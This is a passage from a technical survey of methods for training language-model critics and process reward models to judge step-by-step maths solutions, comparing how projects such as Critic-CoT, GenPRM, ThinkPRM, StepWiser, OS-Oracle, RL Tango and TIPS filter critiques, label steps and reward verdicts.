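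*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write its first critiques. For flawed MATH solutions, the prompt included a reference solution and a hint that the attempt might contain mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo then deleted phrases such as "According to the reference", since the trained critic would have no reference to cite. In a second stage, the newly trained critic critiqued its own solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo took over when repeated attempts failed.

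A model that sees the reference answer when it writes a critique can reach the right verdict without finding the mistake. Tang and colleagues describe critiques that approve every intermediate step and then reject the last one because its answer differs from the reference. A critic learns little from such critiques if it will have to judge solutions without a reference answer.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write a prose analysis of each step and a Python program to check it. They ran the program and added its output to the text before the model gave its verdict. When the output contradicted the analysis, QwQ-32B usually reconsidered until the two agreed. The critic they trained also writes and runs code. For ThinkPRM, by contrast, Khalifa and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote the critiques, only the problem and the solution,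 and used human labels afterwards to select critiques.

### How the filters work

The five projects differ in what a critique must do to stay in the training data:

| Project | Critique writer | Extra information | Condition for keeping a critique of a flawed solution | Examples kept | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCritique-76k | GPT-4o | Reference solution, sometimes with details of the error | More than 3 of 10 revisions reach the right answer | 76,321 | Llama3-8B and 70B |
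| Critic-CoT | GPT-4-Turbo, then the trained critic | Reference solution for flawed MATH solutions | A revision reaches the right answer | 126,362 for GSM8K, 188,455 for MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
| SCRIT | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Reference solution | The same model finds no error in the correction | 342,000, cut to 170,000 for balance | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| GenPRM | QwQ-32B | Output of its own code | Every verdict agrees with a rollout label | 23,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, 7B and 32B |
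| ThinkPRM | QwQ-32B-Preview | None | Every verdict agrees with a human label | 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 14B, and QwQ-32B-Preview |

Zheng, Lou and colleagues filter critiques differently depending on whether the solution's final answer is right. If it is wrong, they discard critiques that find no error. They also discard critiques that find an error but lead to a revision with another wrong answer, even though the mistake may be in the revision, not the critique. If the final answer is right, they keep critiques that approve every step and discard those that object to any.

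The rule for right answers needs no step labels, but it mishandles solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The ProcessBench annotations showed that some solutions do this. The *Critic-CoT* rule discards critiques that catch the wrong step and keeps those that miss it as training examples. Xi and colleagues also discard objections to right-answer solutions, and acknowledge that some of these solutions may have flawed reasoning.

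Step labels avoid this problem if they are accurate. ThinkPRM keeps a critique only if its verdict on every step matches the PRM800K label. It also removes critiques longer than 4,096 tokens, because the model writing them often repeated the same reasoning in long outputs. The remaining critiques draw on about 8,000 human step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K.

GenPRM replaces the human labels with a measure that Zhao and colleagues call relative progress. They estimate how often completions reach the right answer when started just before a step and just after it, then divide the second rate by the first. If the ratio is below 0.8, they label the step wrong. For example, if 60% of completions succeed from before a step and 45% from after it, the ratio is 0.75, so the step is labeled wrong even though many completions still reach the right answer. A simpler rule would accept any step from which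 at least one completion succeeds. The 7B critic averaged 75.2 on ProcessBench with relative progress, 73.2 with the simpler rule, and 72.3 when only steps that caused no drop were accepted. Zhao and colleagues then keep a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts agree with the labels on every step, which removed about 51% of the solutions.

In SCRIT, the model that wrote the correction also checks whether it is sound, without seeing the reference. This check looks weak, because Tang and colleagues saw the model approve wrong steps in this setting. It still helped, since removing it lowered the score from 40.2 to 37.2 in runs with 10,000 examples.

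All these filters tend to keep easy cases. SCRIT's check passed 91.8% of critiques on GSM8K problems and 27.1% on olympiad problems. A filter that requires every step verdict to match also favours short solutions. A writer that judges each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would judge every step of a sound ten-step solution correctly only about 35% of the time. The training set may therefore have the fewest examples of the cases a critic finds hardest to judge.

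### One solution and two critiques

Xi and colleagues give an example that readers can run through a filter by hand. The problem asks how many positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The generator copies the inequality correctly in step 1. In step 2 it factors the left side correctly but changes the 20 to 16, writing (x + 2)² < 16, and it eventually answers 5. The correct answer is 2, since only x = 1 and x = 2 satisfy the original inequality. The labels are "correct" for step 1 and "incorrect" for step 2.

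Suppose a model writes two critiques of this solution:

- Critique A approves step 2 because x² + 4x + 4 does equal (x + 2)², and places the first error later.
- Critique B rejects step 2 because the 20 has become 16.

A label filter compares each critique's verdicts with the labels. Critique A's verdict on step 2 doesn't match the label, so the filter removes it. The filter correctly keeps Critique B, whose verdicts match the labels on both steps.

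Suppose critique B had rejected step 2 by claiming that x² + 4x + 4 does not factor as (x + 2)². That claim is false, but the verdicts are the same, so the critique would still pass. It could also pass a revision filter, because a generator told not to factor might subtract 4 from both sides and test values in x² + 4x < 16. The inequality holds for 1 and 2 but not for 3, which gives the right answer.

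Critics sometimes find the faulty step but correct it wrongly. Tang and colleagues describe a problem about handshakes in which the critic identified the same faulty step as the human annotator, but changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. Because of such cases, they required a valid correction in their tests as well as the right step.

*Critic-CoT* gives an idea of how often bad reasoning gets through a filter. Zheng, Lou and colleagues hand-checked 100 kept critiques of wrong solutions from each of two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and counted a critique as valid only if it identified both the first error and the reason for it. 86% of the GSM8K critiques and 85% of the MATH critiques were valid, so about one in seven of these training examples had the wrong step, the wrong reason or both. For solutions with right answers, all 100 GSM8K critiques were valid, but 8% of the MATH critiques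 had approved a faulty step.

Xi and colleagues report a much lower figure, with crowd workers judging only 1.2% of sampled MathCritique-76k entries to be of low quality. Their filter was stricter and GPT-4o had more help, but they do not define "low quality", and the workers may have missed errors.

Requiring several successful revisions helps filter out useless critiques that pass because the generator ignores them and finds the answer itself. How well this works depends on the difficulty of the problem. The Llama3-8B generator in these experiments solved 17.2% of MATH problems unaided. If a useless critique left it with that chance on each of ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 85% of the time, but more than three would succeed only about 8% of the time. On GSM8K, where the generator solved 54.8% unaided, more than three attempts would succeed about 90% of the time,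 so the useless critique would usually pass.

### Which filters help

Khalifa and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of two filters. One kept the 65,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. The other kept the 128,000 whose verdict on the last step agreed with the correctness of the final answer, regardless of the other steps. The researchers trained a 1.5B critic on each set and used it to guide a generator, which proposed several possible next steps and continued from those the critic scored highest. The generator did clearly better on MATH problems when guided by the critic trained on the smaller set.

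*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes an experiment outside mathematics that used explanations written by DeepSeek-V3 to train a model to choose between general responses. Keeping all the explanations worked better than filtering out those whose verdict disagreed with the human choice. People often disagree about which response is better, so disagreeing with the human choice is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than misjudging an equation. Similarly, in the Countdown experiments, models still learned useful habits from examples with wrong answers.

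Some researchers have tried to check the reasoning itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful as guidance, because a revision can succeed even after a vague comment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a model's critique with a human one. Its automatic comparison was 85.71% accurate, and the paper reports that errors in the comparison made training unstable. Good human critiques are also expensive to collect, so *EnGRICH* (2026) turns a limited number of them into criteria that apply to other data. The last two projects concern preferences between responses, and nobody has shown that their methods would catch a false objection to a step in a proof.

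### How good the critics are

Critics trained this way can do well, though the projects use different tests. Xi and colleagues measured how often a critic could tell whether a whole solution was right. On MATH, their Llama3-8B critic judged 75.7% of solutions correctly, their 70B critic 82.3%, and GPT-4o 85.4%. When the Llama3-8B generator used the critiques to revise its work, its MATH accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.3% with the 8B critic and to 33.9% with the 70B critic.

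The *Critic-CoT* model judged its own solutions. It was right about 92.3% of them on GSM8K, but accepting every solution would have scored 91.7%, so its ability to catch errors is more informative. On MATH500, it flagged 73.7% of the solutions with wrong answers, while a version trained to give step verdicts without explanations flagged only 35.9%. The model with explanations also raised more false alarms, as 66.1% of the solutions it flagged were wrong, compared with 80.2% for the version without them.

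GenPRM reports the strongest result on the standard ProcessBench test. Its 7B critic averaged 75.2 over the four sets when it wrote one critique per step, while a model trained on the same data to answer only "Yes" or "No" averaged 60.0. The code in the critiques mattered less than the prose. With eight critiques per step, a critic trained only on the prose averaged 78.8, and one trained on both averaged 80.5.

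GenPRM scores well above DeepCritic's average of about 66, but its 7B base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already scored far higher on the DeepCritic tests than DeepCritic's base, even without training as a critic. Much of GenPRM's lead may therefore come from reasoning ability that its base model had before it was trained on any critiques.

The ThinkPRM results help separate what the base model could already do from what it learned from a few examples. The table gives scores on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and the share of outputs that were unusable because the critic never finished or gave no valid verdict.

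| Base model | Score before | Score after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

These scores are based on yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, so they are not comparable with GenPRM's, which are based on locating the first error. The three smaller models improved partly because they learned to finish and to answer in the right form. That can't explain why QwQ-32B-Preview improved by more than 22 points, since it produced more unusable outputs than before.

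The measured gain from fine-tuning also depends on how the untrained model is prompted. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained 14B model to look for the first wrong step before answering yes or no, its score rose from 72.8 to 77.7. Compared with that higher score, fine-tuning added about 10 points instead of 14.5.

In one ThinkPRM training example, the critique approves all seven steps of a solution to an easy problem about a square, mostly in two or three sentences per step. Such critiques are shallow by DeepCritic's standards. Yet in a sample output, the trained 14B model stops to question a step about cutting a cube from a block and tries to picture the shape. It probably acquired this habit in earlier training and learned from the examples mainly how to apply it to solutions it didn't write.

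Some evidence suggests that these critics work outside mathematics. ThinkPRM-14B, trained only on mathematics, was better at helping select answers than a scalar step scorer trained on all of PRM800K, by 8 points on 86 graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. SCRIT, trained on mathematics, raised the share of science solutions that were correct after critique from 52.8% to 61.4%. Most of that gain came from MMLU-STEM, one of three test sets, and accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, the hardest. Training on 10,000 science critiques instead of mathematics raised the average to 67.4%.

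### Whether a fixed set of critiques stops teaching

The main objection to imitation is that a fixed set of critiques limits what a model can learn. The examples show how another model judged certain solutions, but the critic never learns which of its own judgements are wrong. Once it can reproduce the examples, more passes over them add little. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives a similar reason for following imitation with GRPO. It says that the data's coverage and the model's ability to generalize limit fine-tuning on critiques from a stronger model.

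In DeepCritic, reinforcement learning added 9 to 13 points after fine-tuning, which supports the objection. The SCRIT critic trained without references also supports it, since that critic quickly levelled off less than one point above the untrained model. StepWiser also directly tests offline imitation.

However, the level at which a critic stalls seems to depend on the quality of the critiques. With references, SCRIT's score kept rising, from 40.2 with 10,000 examples to 45.1 with 170,000. Repeating the process twice more, each time with the improved model writing the critiques, brought further gains. Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 made it better at selecting solutions to MATH problems but worse outside mathematics, which fits the worry about coverage.

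Defenders of imitation can also cite these critics' gains from longer thinking at test time. Khalifa and colleagues prompted ThinkPRM to recheck its work in up to four rounds, with phrases such as "Let me double check". On 200 Omni-MATH problems, its score kept improving as it wrote more, while the untrained version of the same model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. GenPRM's 7B critic gained 5.3 points on ProcessBench from averaging eight critiques per step, with the largest gains on the harder sets. Khalifa and colleagues found little difference between rechecking one critique and sampling several when both used the same number of tokens.

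This reply is limited because training happens once, while longer thinking uses more compute on every solution the critic judges, which matters when the critic supervises a large training run. The benefit also isn't specific to imitation, since DeepCritic improved with voting over eight critiques.

The strongest results from imitation also depend on reinforcement learning that others did earlier. ThinkPRM and GenPRM mostly start from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A small set of critiques can evidently turn such a model into a good critic. To learn whether reinforcement learning on critiques would add more, researchers would have to apply it to one of these critics and compare the result with further imitation using the same amount of compute. Zhao and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as future work for GenPRM but did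 not try it.

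## Rewarding a separate verdict on every step

Xiong and colleagues built StepWiser on the view that a critic learns more from practice than from a fixed set of example critiques. DeepCritic received a single reward for a whole critique, whereas StepWiser treats each step as a separate task with its own critique and reward.

This approach needs solutions split into steps that a critic can sensibly judge separately, and a label for every step. Xiong and colleagues produced both without human annotators.

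### Dividing a solution into steps

According to *PDCR* (2026), developers most often divide solutions into steps with simple text rules. It also describes two alternatives, fine-tuning the generator to mark its own steps and dividing the text based on how confident the generator is about its next token.

A common rule splits a solution's text into steps at blank lines, which often separates things that belong together. In one solution by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" form one step and the equation they introduce forms the next, so the first step gives a critic nothing to check. Xiong and colleagues wanted each step to serve a single purpose and follow an unbroken line of reasoning, with a new step beginning when the solution enters a new phase, such as checking an answer after solving for it.

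To teach this to the generator, Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT and kept up to four correct ones per problem. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then made eight attempts to mark the steps in each solution. They discarded any attempt that altered the text or broke the required format, and fine-tuned the generator on the rest so that it learned to divide a solution into steps while writing it.

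| Generator | Steps per solution, split at blank lines | Steps per solution, self-divided | MATH500 accuracy before | MATH500 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 9.6 | 6.0 | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.9 | 6.8 | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The solutions grew slightly longer in tokens, so the generator was writing bigger steps, not leaving work out. Labelling also takes less compute with bigger steps, because there are fewer of them and each needs its own set of rollouts. The 1.5B model's data shrank from about 5.5 million steps to 3.5 million, which saves roughly 30 million completions at 16 rollouts per step.

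The new steps also helped the critic learn. With reinforcement learning, the 1.5B critic averaged about 36 on ProcessBench when the generator had divided the training solutions into steps, compared with 32.4 or 31.0, depending on the labelling rule, when they were split at blank lines. The change in steps barely affected the performance of scalar step scorers trained on the same data. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to uninformative steps. A different model divided the ProcessBench solutions, so the benefit doesn't depend on testing the critic on steps like those it trained on.

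Dividing reasoning into better steps may matter more for models that reason at length before they answer. Splitting their output at blank lines typically gives more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test such models. *Beyond the First Error* had already described a generator fine-tuned to divide its own long reasoning by meaning, for much the same reasons.

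### Three ways to label a step

For labelling, Xiong and colleagues used 40,000 problems that the generator solved in some of its 16 attempts but not in all of them. After each intermediate step, they had the generator complete the solution 16 times and recorded the share of completions that reached the right answer. Call this success rate p before a step and q after it. They compared three rules for turning the rates into labels:

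- **Any success.** The step is correct if q is above zero.
- **Change in value.** The step is correct if q + α × [B(q) − B(p)] is above zero. Here B(q) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, and α sets how much a change in that chance counts.
- **Ratio.** The step is correct if q ÷ p is above a threshold. This is the measure that Zhao and colleagues call relative progress in GenPRM.

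For the 7B model, they set the ratio threshold at 0.7, α at 0.8 and n at 4. They chose the ratio threshold and α mainly by training scalar scorers, which takes less computation than reinforcement learning.

Suppose a step lowers the success rate from 60% to 30%. Under the first rule the step is correct, because some completions still succeed. It is also correct under the second rule. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds falls from 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974 to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.760, and 0.30 + 0.8 × (0.760 − 0.974) is about 0.13, which is above zero. The step would be incorrect under this rule only if the success rate fell to about 24% or lower. Under the ratio rule the step is incorrect, because 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, which is below 0.7.

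The second rule is therefore lenient when the generator succeeds often, since four attempts will probably include a success. It is much stricter when success is rare. Both the second rule and the ratio rule label a step incorrect if the success rate falls from 10% to 7%.

Xiong and colleagues object to the any-success rule because it treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. But with the 7B settings, the other two rules also label both steps correct. They differ from the any-success rule only when the success rate falls sharply.

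Some tolerance is sensible, because 16 completions give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate were 50% both before and after a harmless step, chance alone would push the measured ratio to 0.7 or below about 17% of the time. Rollout labels can also be biased, for example when a generator recovers from a false step.

The any-success rule can make the opposite error and label an incorrect step correct, because one lucky completion out of 16 is enough. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) examines steps with few successful completions in problems that combine text and images. Those completions often succeed for incidental reasons, such as a later self-correction. In training, these steps act like incorrect steps mislabeled as correct.

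### The reward, and two ways that learning can fail

For each task, the StepWiser critic receives the problem, the earlier steps and one new step. It must state the goal of the new step, check its logic, method and calculations, and then answer "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The critic writes four critiques per task, and GRPO compares their rewards.

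Because there are only two possible verdicts, a critic can earn many rewards by giving the same one every time. Under the any-success rule, 70.2% of the 1.5B generator's steps were labelled correct, so a critic that approved every step would be right that often. Under the ratio rule with a threshold of 0.8, the share was 56.5%. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded tasks from the larger class until both classes were the same size.

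Other step datasets have the same imbalance. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that existing scalar scorers call too many steps correct, and attributes this to the usual training objective and the surplus of correct steps in datasets such as PRM800K. Another remedy is to repeat the rarer examples, which doesn't waste labels. *Athena* (2025) tests this on a scalar scorer that chose among eight answers to visual mathematics problems. Showing the scorer each flawed solution twice raised accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.2%, and showing each one ten times gave 74.9%. It is unclear whether repetition would work better for a critic trained with reinforcement learning.

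The other failure occurs when all four critiques give the same verdict, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. StepWiser's outputs became less varied during training, especially in the 7B model, and it stopped improving after about 200 updates.

Xiong and colleagues eased this problem with a technique from DAPO. With GRPO's usual limits, an update stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, or down once it reaches 0.8 times. They raised the upper limit to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8. Unlikely tokens in successful critiques could then gain probability faster, so the critic's samples converged more slowly. Training ran for 800 updates of 1,024 tasks each and used more than three million critiques in total.

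### Scores on ProcessBench

For comparison, Xiong and colleagues trained scalar step scorers on the same three sets of labels. The figures below are averages over the four ProcessBench sets.

| Labelling rule | Scalar scorer, 1.5B | StepWiser, 1.5B | Scalar scorer, 7B | StepWiser, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | 27.2 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Change in value | 29.2 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 61.9 |
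| Ratio | 24.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 60.5 |

With change-in-value labels, the 7B critic scored 61.9 and the scalar scorer 39.7. Elsewhere, the paper reports about 41 for the same scalar scorer, which still leaves a gap of about 20 points. Taking the majority verdict of eight critiques raised StepWiser's score to 64.1. Xiong and colleagues think the gain was small because there are only two verdicts to vote on.

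They also conclude that the two progress-based rules give better critics at every model size. Their figures support this for the 7B critic, where those rules added about seven to eight points, but not for the 1.5B critic, where the any-success rule did about as well as the ratio rule and slightly better than the change-in-value rule. The scalar scorers did worst with ratio labels at both sizes.

These scores may not be comparable with those in other papers. ProcessBench separates solutions that contain a wrong step from those that don't, whereas Xiong and colleagues describe separating them by whether the final answer is right. Their detailed percentages all correspond to whole numbers of solutions out of 200 or 500, which fits a division by final answer. This difference could matter in the olympiad-level sets, where many solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. StepWiser's tie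 with the rollout-trained DeepCritic therefore doesn't show that the two critics are equally good. The comparison with the scalar scorers should be fair if the researchers scored both the same way.

In the same comparison, RL Tango, a critic rewarded only for its verdict on the whole solution, scored 43.9. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence for step labels, though later work on outcome labels disputes that conclusion.

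General models have since caught up with StepWiser. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a ProcessBench score of 63.8 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a smaller and newer model that was not trained as a critic. The StepWiser experiments are now more useful for what they show about the parts of the method than for the score.

### What the reasoning, the balancing and the practice add

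Xiong and colleagues retrained the 7B critic with ratio labels, removing one part of the method at a time. The two accuracies below are averages over the four sets.

| Version of the 7B critic | Score | Accuracy when the final answer is wrong | Accuracy when the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.5 | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| No written reasoning before the verdict | 47.9 | 39.8% | 61.8% |
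| No balancing of correct and incorrect steps | 47.9 | 35.8% | 72.8% |

Removing either part lowered performance by 12.6 points. Without balancing, the critic approved too many steps, so it did better on solutions with right answers but located far fewer errors in the others. Xiong and colleagues say this bias grew during training until the critic became unstable.

In their figures, nearly all of the loss from removing written reasoning is on solutions with wrong answers. Accuracy on solutions with correct answers fell by only a point, although they describe the loss as a general decline on both kinds. It makes sense that writing would help mainly with finding errors, because a critic can approve a sound step without working anything out but often has to redo the calculation to reject a false one.

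Balancing may also explain part of StepWiser's lead over the scalar scorers. Those scorers were trained on whole solutions, so their training data probably included more correct steps than incorrect ones. But even without balancing, the critic trained on change-in-value labels scored 49.4, well ahead of the scalar scorer trained on the same labels.

Written reasoning mattered much less for the smaller model. With ratio labels, the 1.5B critic scored 36.2 with reasoning and 34.3 without it. The scalar scorer of the same size scored 24.1, so most of the critic's advantage came with reinforcement learning and very little from writing a critique. At 7B, the scalar scorer scored 35.7, bare verdicts with reinforcement learning scored 47.9, and the full method scored 60.5. Xiong and colleagues explain that a critique draws on the model's existing reasoning ability, which is greater in a stronger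 model.

This suggests that written critiques may not help very small critics enough to justify generating them. The size at which they become worthwhile probably depends on the model family and on what the training rewards. When Fan and colleagues rewarded a 4B Qwen3 model only for its verdict on the whole solution, its ProcessBench score rose by 13.9 points if it reasoned first and by 0.7 points if it gave only labels.

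Xiong and colleagues also tested imitation with the 1.5B model. They sampled critiques, kept those with the right verdicts, and fine-tuned the model on this fixed set. The resulting critic scored 23.1, compared with 36.2 for the critic trained by reinforcement learning and 24.1 for the scalar scorer. Its training loss levelled off early, as the 7B model's did.

This is the most direct evidence for their view, but it concerns only one kind of imitation, in which a model usually trains on examples it wrote itself. A 1.5B model writes poor critiques, whereas GenPRM and ThinkPRM were trained on critiques written by much stronger models. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a small model can learn much from a fixed set of its own critiques, but it doesn't show whether practice works better than copying a strong critic.

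### Right verdicts with faulty reasoning

Rewarding each step's verdict assigns credit more precisely than rewarding a whole critique, but the reward still depends only on the verdict, so a critique that contains an error can still be rewarded. In one of the paper's examples, Cindy's maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each, and the generator assumes that she has two of each. A later step correctly gives the weight of her English book as 3 pounds, and the critic approves it. However, the critique treats the generator's assumption as given, listing the two maths books and two science books among the facts "from the problem statement".

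The critic was judging only the new step, so its verdict was still correct despite the mistake. In training, a critique like this would earn the full reward. Judging steps separately may even encourage such mistakes, since the critic doesn't need to check earlier steps.

### Using the verdicts to improve solutions

Xiong and colleagues first used StepWiser to guide a generator while it worked. The generator writes one step, and the critic judges it. If the critic rejects the step, the generator deletes it and writes another, with up to five attempts.

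In one example, the problem asks for a two-digit number that gives a quotient of 9 and a remainder of 6 when divided by its units digit. The generator calls the digits a and b and correctly obtains 5a − 4b = 3. It then tries b = 3, finds a = 3, and stops. These digits satisfy the equation, but 33 divided by 3 leaves no remainder. The critic rejects the step. On its second attempt, the generator checks each candidate against the problem and finds 78, which is 9 × 8 + 6.

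In a second experiment, the researchers used the critic to choose training data. The 7B generator wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose the one with the best average step score among those with the right final answer. They then fine-tuned the generator on these solutions. The table gives the average of its accuracy on MATH500 and on 1,000 held-out NuminaMath problems. All the critics here were trained on ratio labels.

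| Use | No critic | Scalar scorer | StepWiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the 1.5B generator | 31.2% | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| Guiding the 7B generator | 57.4% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| Choosing training data for the 7B generator | 60.9% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

StepWiser scored higher than the scalar scorer each time, but by at most two points, a small gain compared with the difference of about 25 points on ProcessBench. A scorer that is poor at locating errors seems able to provide much of the benefit of guidance, perhaps because even a crude judgement gives the generator another chance at some of its bad steps.

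When StepWiser guided the 1.5B generator, the discarded steps totaled 885 tokens per MATH500 solution, compared with 476 for the scalar scorer. Xiong and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign that StepWiser detects more errors, which fits its ProcessBench results. But more rejections also give the generator more attempts, and some rejections will be false alarms. The count also excludes the tokens in StepWiser's critiques. Comparing the methods with equal total computation would show more clearly how much the better verdicts help.

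### Cost

Labelling the steps for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, and training the critic took another five. Together they used roughly 3,650 processor-hours, nearly three-quarters of them for labelling. Fine-tuning ThinkPRM-14B took a tiny fraction of that, though this comparison excludes the compute used to generate the critiques it was trained to imitate and to train its base model in reasoning.

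StepWiser replaces the strong critique writer with a large amount of sampling. That could be worthwhile where no strong writer exists, or where developers want a critic that doesn't inherit a larger model's mistakes. It also requires problems whose final answers a program can check, because otherwise the rollouts produce no labels.

### Judging actions on a computer

All of StepWiser's results are in mathematics. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward to train a 7B critic for agents that operate phones, websites and desktop programs. The critic receives the task, the history, a screenshot and the agent's next action, and judges whether the action is correct before the agent carries it out.

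Wu and colleagues took correct actions from existing recordings and made incorrect ones by rule, for example by having the agent type before clicking on a text field or stop before finishing the task. This gave them about 160,000 correct and 150,000 incorrect examples, so they needed no further balancing. They did not infer labels from whether a task succeeded, because successful runs often contain needless actions and it is hard to tell which action ruined a failed one.

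They first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques, in which GPT-4o explained each verdict, and then used reinforcement learning. On 738 actions judged by people, accuracy rose from 58.3% for the untrained model to 63.1% after fine-tuning and 68.0% after reinforcement learning. Rewarding step verdicts evidently helps outside mathematics, but these results can't show whether the examples were necessary.

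Wu and colleagues also noticed that the critic sometimes argued that an action was right and then rejected it. After ordinary GRPO, the written reasoning agreed with the verdict in 90.5% of cases. Adding a small reward for agreement raised this to 99.6%, though accuracy was slightly lower (65.3% instead of 66.1%). The agreement check searches the reasoning for approving or disapproving words and uses another model when those are inconclusive. It tests whether the reasoning supports the verdict, but not whether the claims in the reasoning are true.

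When the trained critic rejected an action, the agent had up to three attempts to propose a better one. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, this raised the agent's success rate from 29.2% to 31.0%. Using GPT-4o as the critic tended to make the agent perform worse.

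## Rewarding only the verdict on the whole solution

Labelling steps took nearly three-quarters of the computing time in the StepWiser experiments. Some researchers believe developers can skip this labelling. They have the critic check every step in writing and then say whether the final answer is right, but reward only that last verdict. A critic can seldom judge a long solution without checking its steps, so a critique that checks them properly should reach the right verdict more often than a careless one. Reinforcement learning would then favour careful checking, even though no label identifies the wrong step. A program can also produce outcome labels easily by comparing final answers.

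*Stepwise Think-Critique* supports the idea by analogy with problem-solving, where rewarding only final answers has taught models to reason in useful intermediate steps. The analogy is imperfect because a model can rarely guess the answer to a hard problem, whereas a critic choosing between two verdicts will often be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that models solving MATH500 problems almost never gave a right answer with flawed reasoning. But when models judged which of two responses people preferred, the right choice came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a small judge model. People's reasons for preferring a response are partly a matter of taste, so the rate may be lower for critics of mathematics.

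### Training the critic alongside the generator

In *RL Tango*, Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a critic and a generator in turns, updating the critic once for every three updates to the generator. The critic judges each step and then gives a final verdict. Its step judgements form part of the generator's reward, but their accuracy does not affect the critic's own reward. The critic earns 1 if its final verdict matches the correctness of the final answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format, which includes a justification for each step.

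Early in training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, and the critic quickly learned to reject everything. StepWiser's critic had the opposite bias when its training data contained too many correct steps. Zha and colleagues kept all the solutions but gave the rarer kind more weight, making each solution's weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of its kind. In a batch of 64 right solutions and 192 wrong ones, each right solution would count √3, or about 1.7, times as much as each wrong one.

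The critic was trained from Qwen2.5-7B without example critiques and averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without critic training. It beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct by about five points on each of the two olympiad-level sets, though the larger model had a slightly higher average overall.

To test whether the step judgements themselves improved, Zha and colleagues used a task in which a program could label every step. The generator joins the last letters of a list of words, taking one word per step. The critic's accuracy on steps rose during training even though they rewarded only its verdict on the whole solution. When they froze the generator, the critic soon stopped improving, which suggests that it needs new mistakes to learn from. This task is unusually favourable to outcome labels because one wrong letter almost always makes the final answer wrong,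 whereas a wrong step in mathematics does so less reliably.

### A model that critiques its own steps

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, a single 1.5B model both solves problems and critiques its own solutions. After each step, it writes a short critique and marks the step 1 or 0. The last mark is for the final answer, and the model earns the critique reward when that mark is right. Only the critique tokens receive this reward, so that it doesn't interfere with the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5.

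*Stepwise Think-Critique* compares versions of its model trained by reinforcement learning with and without the critique reward. With the reward, the model caught 57.3% of wrong steps, up from 31.6%, but accepted 85.1% of correct ones, down from 93.9%. The average harmonic mean of these two rates rose from 46.4 to 67.4. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels for this test. On one of the five test sets, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with 88% of those labels, and the model scored about 71 with either labeller. The scores are not comparable with ProcessBench results, since the model judged its own solutions and was too small to answer reliably in the ProcessBench format.

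### What TIPS outputs and what it rewards

Fan and colleagues make the strongest case for outcome labels. They call their method TIPS, for Thinking-Induced Process Supervision. The critic reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs, and then produces three things in order:

- a passage of reasoning about the solution;
- a label for each paragraph, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong or depends on an earlier wrong paragraph;
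- a final label, 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is not.

The reward is 1 if the final label is right and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if two of eight critiques have the right final label, those two get an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25. The advantage also applies to the step labels, so training changes them even though the reward doesn't depend on whether they are right.

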